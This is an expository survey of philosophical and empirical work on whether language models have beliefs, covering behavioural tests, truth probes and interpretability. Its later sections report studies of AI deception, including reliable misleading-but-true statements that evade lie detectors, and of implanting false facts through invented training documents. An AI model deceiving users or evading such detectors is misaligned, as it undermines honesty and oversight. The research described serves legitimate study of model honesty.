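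Later replications have also weakened the evidence. In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues reported a large multi-laboratory test of a related design. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, and the researchers stressed to some of them that they were free to refuse. These people had less of an excuse, so by the same reasoning they should have changed their minds more than the others, but they did not do so significantly. People who wrote against their own opinion did end up closer to the view they had defended than people who wrote about something neutral. The researchers did not repeat the $1 and $20 payments, so this isn't a direct failure to reproduce the 1959 result. But it is some evidence against a supposed law of belief, and the card-sorting results are now better evidence for stored representations.

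### Beliefs and colours

Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, argues that both sides can be right because they describe different things. He distinguishes attitudes of belief, which people attribute to one another every day, from cognitive states of belief, which some scientists posit as working parts of the mind. He supports the distinction with a double dissociation, in which the same attitude can accompany different cognitive states and the same cognitive states can accompany different attitudes.

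For example, three people in a café all believe that a mug contains hot coffee, but their representations differ in content. Mo, the barista, represents a dark roast from Guatemala at 196°F. Delia, who ordered it, represents something tasty that is hot enough to warn her son about. Her son Roger, who is three, calls any drinking vessel a mug and doesn't know there are different kinds of coffee. Their representations also have different effects, since only Mo will feel proud of the temperature.

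Curry changes Dennett's story about Ella to show the other half of the dissociation. In his version, Brown and Jones know all her dispositions and predict her behaviour equally well, but they disagree about what she believes because they have different general views about what people can believe. Curry concludes that she really believes one thing for Brown and another for Jones. He compares her to a photograph of a dress that spread online in the 2010s, which about 60% of people saw as white and gold and about 30% as blue and black.

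He also thinks that each kind of belief could exist without the other. In a world where nobody attributed beliefs, creatures could have cognitive states of belief but would have no attitudes of belief. If scientists found nothing belief-like inside human heads, people would still have the attitudes that others attribute to them.

A representationalist may object that this is not what people are talking about when they attribute beliefs. When Delia's friend says that Delia blew on the coffee because she believed it was hot, he seems to be talking about something in Delia, and perhaps about what made her do it. Curry considers a version of this objection, that the purpose of attributing beliefs is to understand how others' minds work. He agrees that it can provide a loose and indirect understanding, much as seeing that a mug is blue provides some information about how it reflects light, but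 he denies that this makes the belief and the cognitive state the same thing.

This answer works well for the café, where one everyday description plainly covers three different sets of representations. It is less convincing for Ella. Two people who see different colours in a photograph needn't think either is mistaken, but Brown and Jones are trying to find out something about Ella so that they can help her. If Jones's general theory about people is false, the natural conclusion is that he is wrong about her. Even if we reject Curry's claim that what Ella believes depends on who is asking, the cases of Mo, Delia and Roger still give us reason to accept that one everyday belief can correspond to several cognitive states.

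## Whether language models behave as if they have beliefs, 2023–2026

Delia's belief that her coffee is hot shows in what she says, in the way she blows on the coffee and in her warning to her son. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude mostly produces words. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that its developers first train to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and then train to give helpful replies. These replies are often what a well-informed person would say, but it is unclear how many of the other features of belief we can infer from them.

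Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that we can infer nearly all of it. According to their Whole Hog Thesis, ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, which knows, believes and wants things, makes plans and acts on them. They leave consciousness aside as too hard. Their argument starts from an observation and then adds links between mental features:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If you ask it for the capital of France, it tells you that it is Paris.
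2. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
3. If something regularly gives correct answers to many different questions about a subject, it has some knowledge of that subject.
4. Anything that knows something also believes it.
5. Answering a question is an action. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything that has intentions has goals.
6. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to suit the questions, can reason.
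7. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and it can reason.

### Whether a chatbot really answers

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan warned in 2023 that talking to a chatbot can create a "compelling illusion" of being with a thinking creature. He thought chatbots lack the shared "form of life" that underlies trust and understanding among humans. If he is right, we might treat "ChatGPT answered my question" as loose talk, like "my refrigerator is angry with me today".

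Cappelen and Dever reply that people don't treat such descriptions of ChatGPT as loose talk. If someone says her refrigerator is angry and is asked whether it can really get angry, she will say no, she only meant that the ice machine keeps turning off. But if she says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London, and a friend asks whether it really told her, she will say yes and describe the route. People also say "Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question", and it would be odd if "answered" were literal for Simon and loose for ChatGPT.

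This is good evidence that people mean what they say. But a driver who says her satnav told her to turn left will also stand by it, and hardly anyone infers that the satnav has beliefs and intentions. So "told" and "answered" may have a literal sense that requires only producing the right information. The first step of the argument is plainly true in that sense, but the later steps are doubtful. If the words are taken to require understanding, the later steps are much more plausible, but the sceptic disputes the first step.

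Shanahan and colleagues have also suggested that a chatbot plays the role of a character. Cappelen and Dever object that playing a role takes even more beliefs and plans than simply answering questions. Their objection holds for an actor, but a character in a novel also answers questions and has no plans apart from the author's.

To support the richer reading, Cappelen and Dever claim that people can tell what has a mind well over 99% of the time. But people and dogs also look very different from refrigerators, so we may succeed by recognising bodies, which would not help with a chatbot. Cappelen and Dever raise this worry themselves and answer that readers happily attribute minds to fictional creatures with strange bodies. In the 1991 contest, where judges had only words to go on, half of them took a version of ELIZA for a human. Cappelen and Dever say that people soon see through ELIZA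 and have now talked to language models for far longer. But *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them as human, and more conversation won't necessarily correct that.

### Some features without the rest

Cappelen and Dever imagine someone, Adam, who accepts that Claude answers questions but denies that it knows anything. They ask how Adam finds out what people know, and point out that teachers set exams on the assumption that correct answers show knowledge. If he accepts this inference for students but not for Claude, he needs a reason. He also has no explanation of why Claude keeps getting answers right if they don't come from knowledge.

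They accept that the links can have exceptions. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. Likewise, they say, sensible answers are strong evidence of knowledge, even though Block's look-up machine shows that something could answer sensibly and know nothing.

But the knife is much weaker evidence if Jones is on a stage, because that gives him another reason to hold it. Similarly, we know of another reason for a language model to write what someone with beliefs would write, because developers train it on text by people, who usually write that way. This gives Adam the reason he needs to treat Claude and a student differently. Cappelen and Dever could reply that nothing can imitate believers so well, on so many topics, without knowing things. They may be right, but this is a claim about how such systems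 work, and we can't simply observe that it is true.

Mrs T could say that McKinley was assassinated, but not whether he was dead. Her case doesn't refute the third step, because she could not answer a variety of questions on the topic. But it does suggest checking whether a chatbot can use the same information in many different ways.

Language models can do more than answer questions if programmers add a memory and a way to act. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes agents of this kind that Park and colleagues put in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions. It would be hard to explain these conversations without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires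 on any interpretationist theory, and on any dispositionalist theory that leaves out conscious experience. Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism includes experience, so on his view an agent that acted and reasoned like a believer but felt nothing would be a borderline case of belief.

### Whether mistakes count against a mind

Language models sometimes make mistakes that no ordinary adult would make. When Cappelen and Dever asked an early version of ChatGPT for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it named a man who had supposedly walked across in about five hours at low tide in 1975. When they then asked whether anyone could cross on foot, it explained why this was impossible. Douglas Hofstadter had called the answers "cluelessly clueless" when he asked an older model similar questions.

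Cappelen and Dever reply that eight-year-olds also contradict themselves, make things up and ignore questions, but nobody doubts that children that age have minds. A critic could say that the models' errors are too frequent, too wild or in the wrong places. The reply to the first point is that success rates depend on which tasks we choose. An early model solved 1% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, while people solved 78%, but the model would beat most children on some other tasks.

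They think some wild errors and some errors on easy tasks have ordinary explanations. One example uses the puzzle about ferrying a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a small boat. When told that the boat was big enough for everything, ChatGPT still gave the usual solution with all its crossings. When they asked it to read the puzzle carefully and not assume it was a familiar one, it put everything in the boat and crossed once. A student who had skimmed the question might make the same mistake, and the same advice would help.

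This is a convincing reply to the claim that one absurd answer proves there is no mind. But it also makes it easy to excuse every failure while counting every success as evidence of a mind. A fairer test would state in advance what a system should do if it has a certain belief, then check its other answers and choices against that prediction.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test like this on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read about a patient and judged whether he had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science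 experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

For every case they used 16 prompts. One asked for a probability, and two asked the model to choose from five ranges or descriptions, such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four levels of risk in three different ways. For example, these three instructions are equivalent for anyone who just wants the best average result:

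- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen him, given that missing the disease is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.
- Decide whether to accept a bet that gains 4 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't.

The instructions here state what each outcome is worth, so the model's decisions should depend mainly on the probability it assigns to the disease. By contrast, we couldn't infer Ruth's belief from her umbrella because we didn't know how much she minded getting wet.

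Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single hidden number for each case could account for all 16 responses. They call it *z*, put it between 0 and 1, and interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation is

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. The equation is easier to follow in an equivalent form:

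odds of "yes" = (odds of z ÷ odds of t)^β

Here t is the tipping point, the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Because β is always positive, a higher z makes "yes" more likely. A larger β makes the choice depend more sharply on whether z is above or below t. In a separate equation, the stated probabilities vary around an average of z.

One of the patients was a physically active man of 70 with no diabetes or high blood pressure. If z is 0.3 for him, its odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43. If the instruction is to screen at 20% or more, and the model's tipping point, t, is also 0.2, the odds of t are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. With β = 3, the odds of "yes" are (0.43 ÷ 0.25)³, or about 5, a probability of 83%. The table gives the probability of "yes" for all four levels of risk and three values of β.

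| Instruction | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen at 5% or more | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Screen at 10% or more | 79% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Screen at 20% or more | 63% | 83% | Over 99% |
| Screen at 33.3% or more | 46% | 39% | 18% |

An observer can also infer z from the decisions. Suppose β is 3 and the model says "yes" at 10%, "yes" at 20% and "no" at 33.3%. If z is 0.3, the probability of those three decisions is 0.98 × 0.83 × 0.61 = 0.50. If z is 0.1, it is 0.50 × 0.08 × 0.99 = 0.04. The decisions are therefore more than 12 times as probable if z is 0.3 as if it is 0.1, and the observer should expect the model to state a probability nearer to 30% than to 10%.

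### What strong and weak models did

Smolin and Wilder estimated the tipping points and the values of β from most of the cases and kept a fifth of the cases for testing. For each test case, they worked out z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also worked out z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements.

For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models, whose decisions still tended to follow z, but weakly and with a lot of noise. The strongest models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed threshold.

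Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, predicting kinds of decisions they had not used to make the estimates. They used decisions from two of the three ways of presenting a risk to predict those from the third, did the same with the three domains, and also combined the two tests. For the strongest models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, they were significantly less accurate than before.

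Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and found no detectable improvement. If a model judged patients differently when it bet on them than when it screened them, a second number should have helped. Similar evidence would support attributing a single state of thirst to a rat.

For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together, so asking these models for a probability is a good way to measure z. It is much less informative for weak models. Weak models also had different tipping points for equivalent instructions, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. The strongest models showed hardly any of these inconsistencies.

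The models' scores are slightly harder to compare because Smolin and Wilder could use a case only if all 16 responses were in a readable format. All of GPT-5.6 Terra's cases met this requirement, but only 63% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases did, so some of the weaker models' scores cover only the cases in which they followed the format instructions.

### What the hidden number leaves out

A simple program could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from his age and blood pressure and compare it with whatever threshold it received. That one hidden number would predict the program's decisions perfectly, yet most people would not say that the program believed anything about him. A good score in one domain is therefore weak evidence of belief. The same model's success with both werewolves and experiments is stronger evidence, because nobody wrote a separate formula for each.

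All 16 prompts about a patient also concern a single proposition, that he has kidney disease. The decisions show that a model can use this judgement in several ways, as Evans required of a belief, but not whether it would combine the judgement with others, for example by avoiding a drug that is bad for the kidneys. So the experiment barely tests whether a model's judgements combine freely, as Stich thought beliefs typically do.

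Smolin and Wilder studied only one-off decisions about questions with two possible answers, which they call a very limited part of what people use language models for. They say that something quite unlike the human mechanism might produce the same pattern, and that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. An interpretationist has more reason to take the results as evidence of belief.

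### Studies that find words and choices out of step

Other researchers have reported less coherent behaviour. In 2025 Arka Pal and colleagues tested whether language models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs and concluded that the models' confidence and actions don't align. In 2026 Chacha Chen and colleagues found that models' probabilities don't consistently obey the rules of probability. Under those rules, anyone who gives rain a 60% chance must give no rain a 40% chance.

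*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often say accurately how uncertain they were but didn't use this to limit their losses. Even when errors carried severe penalties, the models acted as if the penalties were close to zero.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions, without assuming anything about the model's preferences. They asked for a probability and a decision about each patient in separate conversations, then applied two tests. The first is whether the decision reveals something about the patient that the stated probability left out. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% chance of a disease and orders further tests for half of them. If 30% of those it tests have the disease and only 10% of the others do, the model fails,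 because its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities don't. The second is whether decisions change in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. This test is needed because a system that gave random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the first.

Yamin and colleagues found that, in medical tasks from four settings, models used information in their decisions that they had not stated. The discrepancy was fairly small for the strongest models. This agrees with Smolin and Wilder's results, but the two studies are not fully independent because Wilder worked on both.

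Pal's and Chen's findings conflict with Smolin and Wilder's less than they appear to. Suppose a model says that an event has a 60% chance, but refuses a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Anyone who gave the event more than a 33.3% chance should accept. But if the model always accepts such bets when its stated probability is above 70% and refuses them otherwise, an observer who knows this can predict every bet, as they might for a person who dislikes gambling. The model would fail a test of whether its stated probabilities agree with the ones its bets imply, but pass a test of whether its stated probabilities predict its bets.

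The right test depends on what we want to know. A single number that explains a wide range of behaviour may be enough to attribute a belief. A hospital that relied on a model's stated probabilities would also want them to have their usual meaning. There is some evidence that models' confidence at least responds appropriately to the information they receive. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models had high confidence when given evidence that fitted the question and low confidence when given irrelevant evidence.

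The finding that models ignored severe penalties is harder to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's results. In their terms, the tipping point did not move when the stakes changed, whereas in their own study the strongest model's tipping points were close to the instructed ones. Weaker models did progressively worse, so part of the disagreement may come from testing models of different strength. The tasks may also matter. A model might weigh the risks well when deciding about a patient and badly when deciding whether to trust its own answer. To find out, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of task.

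### Which thing would have the beliefs

Suppose one user tells Claude that the corner shop is shut, and another tells it in a separate conversation that the shop is open. The same trained network produces both sets of replies. If Claude believes what it has been told, it is unclear what "Claude" refers to.

One candidate for the believer is the network itself, which would then have contradictory beliefs, or perhaps no belief about the shop at all. Another is an instance, meaning the network together with the text of one conversation, in which case there would be two believers who disagree. A third is a persona, the character a network takes on, which might stay the same across many conversations and change when a user asks the model to play somebody else. Philosophers including Chalmers (2025) and Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin (2026) have discussed these options.

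To compare the first two candidates, Smolin and Wilder tested two models of middling strength or below, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each domain. Each model first reasoned about each case five separate times without giving a number. Smolin and Wilder then drew five separate stated probabilities from each piece of reasoning, for a total of 750 (30 × 5 × 5) per model in each domain.

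About half of the variance in the stated probabilities for a given case was associated with the reasoning they followed. If only the network mattered, answers that followed the same reasoning would have been no closer to one another than to the rest. For example, suppose the average answer for one patient varies between pieces of reasoning with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the answers after any one piece vary around their average with the same standard deviation. Both variances are 10² = 100, so the share associated with the reasoning is 100 ÷ (100 + 100), or one half.

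This share covers only the variation within a single case. It leaves out the much more obvious difference between the probabilities a model gives for a healthy patient and a sick one, so it doesn't mean that half of what a model believes comes from the conversation.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder gave all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. They could usually predict some of a model's responses from others, even when the others followed different reasoning about the same case, so instances of one network tend to have similar beliefs. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when the responses followed the same reasoning. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it will sometimes be useful to attribute a belief to an instance rather than to the network.

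That disagreement is a reason to keep track of instances when predicting behaviour, but it doesn't show that each instance is a separate believer. A doctor who assesses the same patient on Monday and Thursday may also reach two different estimates, and she is still one person. But on Thursday she can remember her earlier estimate and ask herself why she changed her mind. The branches had no access to one another, so none of them could detect or resolve the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder did not vary the persona, so someone who thinks the persona is the believer could say that all the branches belonged to one character that hadn't yet made up its mind.

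## Whether beliefs can be found inside language models, 2022–2026

Smolin and Wilder worked out a model's degree of belief, z, entirely from what it wrote. The network might contain a quantity that matches z, or z might only be a convenient summary, as 0.2 might be for Ruth. Researchers can look for such a quantity in a language model because they can record every number the network computes while it processes a sentence, change some of them, and run it again from the same starting point.

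### How a probe works

Researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier that extracts one piece of information from the network's activity. A language model splits text into tokens, which are often whole words, and represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. It updates these lists in a series of steps called layers. Information only moves forwards through a sentence, so the last word's list is the most likely to reflect the whole sentence. The probe receives only this list, taken from one layer, and outputs a probability that the sentence is true.

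Suppose the list contained only two numbers, a and b. A researcher runs many sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" through the model, records a and b each time, and labels each sentence true or false. The probe calculates

probability of "true" = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = ua + vb + c

Training starts with u, v and c at zero and adjusts them in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the labels. If a is 3 for every true sentence and 1 for every false one, while b is always 0, training might stop at u = 2, v = 0 and c = −4. v stays at 0 because it is multiplied by b, so changing it would not change the outputs. The last two sentences in the table were not in the training set.

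| Sentence | a | b | Probe's output | Actually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 3 | 0 | 88% | True |
| Paris is in Japan | 1 | 0 | 12% | False |
| Paris is not in France | 3 | 1 | 88% | False |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | 1 | 12% | True |

In this imaginary network, *a* registers whether the two place names go together, and *b* registers the word "not". The probe classifies every training sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Nobody could have distinguished *a* from truth using only the training sentences.

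### The first truth probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth to check that it had picked up something general. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a model from Meta and added a seventh set of statements, about capital cities. Their probes' accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the subject and the layer.

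They then tried negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half were true, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. These are the results for one of the later layers.

| Statements in the test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | 82% | 77% |
| With "not", after training without any | 37% | 46% |
| With "not", after training that included some about the other subject | 57% | 63% |

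The probe was right about negated scientific facts only 37% of the time, so reversing its answers would have made them right 63% of the time. It was evidently detecting a feature that correlates with truth in statements without negation but tends to correlate with falsehood in negated ones.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a different method that needs no labels. The researcher gives the probe pairs of sentences, one the negation of the other, and trains it to assign them probabilities that add up to 1, with one close to 0. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy that was often above 80%. But a probe could meet both requirements by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes nearly did this. In the last layer, their outputs averaged 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and they were right only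 55% of the time. Burns and colleagues' procedure for hiding the word "not" from the probe did not work on these sentences.

Better training sets can deal with negation, and later probes handle it. It is harder to distinguish truth from common belief. Researchers need correct labels, so they must use settled facts, which are mostly also in textbooks, widely believed and easy to check online. A probe that detected whether most people believe a statement would score almost as well as one that detected whether it is true.

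Even a probe that did detect truth might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who predicts share prices well by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, which show in the shares he buys. Similarly, a probe may extract the truth from information that the network contains but never uses to work out what is true.

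### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the same two philosophers go on to propose four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

The first is accuracy. What researchers read from the state should mostly be true on questions the model ought to be able to answer. The test uses settled facts, for much the same reason that Davidson's interpreter starts with obvious matters such as the weather. True beliefs are also supposed to explain why the model performs so well, and a state that was usually wrong could not explain that.

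Coherence means that the readings fit together logically. If the reading for "Paris is in France" is high, the reading for "Paris is not in France" should be low. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 100%.

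Uniformity requires a single method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, so a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against this in 2023, when the pattern separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between plain and negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein say uniformity is partly for researchers' convenience. A network that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single kind of state that was belief.

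The last condition, use, requires the state to influence the model's output in the way a belief would. To test this, researchers change the state and check how the output changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to carry in the rain. Suppose a researcher pushes its activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the pattern for false statements. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

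This test is harder to apply to beliefs than to grammar. If someone changes a network's record of the word "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". When someone changes a belief, the expected change in output depends on the model's goal, since a model whose goal is to mislead the user would use the same belief to give the opposite advice. Chisholm and Geach's objection to behaviourism therefore also applies to interventions on a network's internal states.

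The criteria of coherence and use take account of the whole pattern that holistic attribution requires, because coherence concerns how a state fits with other beliefs and use concerns what the state does in combination with goals. Testing for accuracy and uniformity also requires many sentences, but a probe could meet both criteria even if the network never used what the probe detects.

### What later probes can detect

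Many researchers want truth probes so that they can catch models lying. To test a lie detector, they need cases where they know what the model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used two kinds of cases. In the first, prompts gave 31 models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, various reasons to lie. Two probes and two other detectors all tended to do better on more capable models. In the second, researchers had trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief. The models revealed this belief in their written reasoning, and the belief also affected tasks outside their training.

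On these 13 models, both probes did much worse. A detector that read the models' written reasoning was still right about 82% of the time, averaged over lies and honest answers. But Cooney had used the same sort of written reasoning to confirm the models' beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models could also deceive reliably by making misleading statements that weren't false. A probe that looks for falsehood has nothing to detect in such statements. They are deceptive because the speaker wants someone to draw the wrong conclusion, and wanting is a different attitude from believing.

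### A log of a system's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposes that researchers explain AI systems by identifying their attitudes to propositions, including beliefs, goals, degrees of confidence and suppositions. His long-term aim is a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes, which he calls thought logging.

Such a log has to record whole propositions, not just which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The log also has to record the system's attitude to each proposition, since a system that believes there has been an earthquake is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. A system may also merely suppose that there has been an earthquake, to work out what would follow.

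Chalmers says that a network's activity would encode the attitudes active at a given moment, while its weights would encode stored ones, including beliefs not in use. A log based only on activity would therefore miss most of a system's beliefs.

Lewis allowed his interpreter to know every physical fact about Karl. Researchers who study a language model are close to that position, but they still have no agreed method for working out what it believes. One approach is to train the model to report its own beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that training based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. In their example, a model reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. The developers have no measurements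 of sunshine, so they can't directly reward correct answers about it. A model that gives its own best guess and one that gives whatever the developers would accept may do equally well in training and differ only later. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce an honest model.

Chalmers also expects that "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI systems and may need refining. He suggests a broader category, generalised propositional attitudes, which includes map-like representations and even a thermostat's record of the temperature. This avoids some arguments about whether AI systems have minds, but it also changes the question of whether mental states match computational ones. If researchers adjust a category until it fits the computational states they find, that fit is not evidence that the everyday category matched those states.

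### Implanting a false fact

One way to know what a model ought to believe is to put the belief there. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, mostly one at a time. Some were plausible, such as that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

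- **Prompting.** They told the model the false fact, using the most convincing of 20 prompts.
- **Direct editing.** They altered the weights associated with particular facts.
- **Training on invented documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts from a world where the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Their tests of generality used tasks that depended on the fact without asking about it directly. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The belief should also affect its advice on safety in commercial bakeries and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance spending, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and training on documents both did well, except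 on the absurd facts. Direct editing did badly, and often changed one consequence of a fact without changing the others.

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. Models that had only been prompted with the false fact often gave way, while models trained on documents mostly kept the belief and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, did not consistently give up its implanted beliefs when it reasoned for longer.

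For the internal test, they trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted facts. The probe classified most of the implanted facts as true, and the facts these had replaced as false, whether the implanting was done by prompting or by training on documents. So it gave similar results for a belief that survived argument and one that often did not, and missed a difference that the broader pattern of behaviour revealed.

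For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues used a smaller model implanted with 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained new probes to separate false statements from true ones, including implanted ones, and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes could pick out most of the false facts, but they failed on all those about events after the model's original training and on three of the five about slightly earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe can detect a difference even if the model doesn't disbelieve the implanted facts. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might respond to traces of that.

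The model with the false law of gravity is an in-between case in Schwitzgebel's sense. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when it had to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly said that the law was false. Saying that the model believes the law is therefore a good guide to how it will solve physics problems but a poor guide to how it will assess a text that states the law.

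### Words a model is ready to say

Probes start with a property that the researcher has chosen. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead looked for internal states that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it ever does. They worked at Anthropic and mostly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how small changes in activity would affect what the model wrote at that point and later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. Apart from a rescaling step, their method gives

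word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activity at one point in the text, J is the average effect of that activity on the final layer, and W is the model's fixed table for turning final-layer activity into a score for each word. Averaging picks out activity that generally disposes the model to say a word, rather than activity that leads to it in only one sentence.

When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity for "spider" with that for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

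They also exchanged "France" for "China" in several prompts, and the same change altered the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. One internal state was therefore serving several purposes, as Evans required of a belief. The method was less reliable when tested across countries, months, animals and numbers, where 76 of 192 exchanges worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. It worked particularly badly for numbers, perhaps because the model represents them in a form that the method doesn't capture.

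In another experiment, most of what a probe picked up had little effect of its own on the model's answer, so a successful probe may reveal little about what the model uses. The researchers made a probe for each unspoken step, such as "China", and split each probe into a combination of up to 25 of these word-related patterns, which accounted for only 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the combination gave the expected answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the word-related activity fixed.

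### Knowing that a passage is in Spanish

The clearest evidence about how mental states map onto computational states comes from an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They gave a model different tasks involving Spanish passages that never mentioned the language, and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
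| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether it switches language partway, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

They found the same division across eight passages. Changing the state affected the model when it had to report the language or reason about it, but not when it only had to write in it. Stich drew a similar distinction between beliefs and the states behind a speaker's sense of grammar. Saying that the model "knows the passage is in Spanish" seems to describe at least two computational states, one that is available for reasoning and one that keeps the Spanish fluent. A defender of a one-to-one mapping could say that only the first is knowledge, though it would be odd to deny that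 a person writing fluent Spanish knew what language it was in.

These patterns are still far from a record of beliefs. The method mainly finds single words, so it can reveal "spider" but not the proposition that the animal is a spider. It also doesn't distinguish belief from other attitudes. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in several layers, but the model wasn't believing anything about oranges.

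The word "workspace" in the title comes from a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with them before publication. Gurnee and colleagues made some of the later findings in response to the neuroscientists' questions.

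### Belief without a matching state

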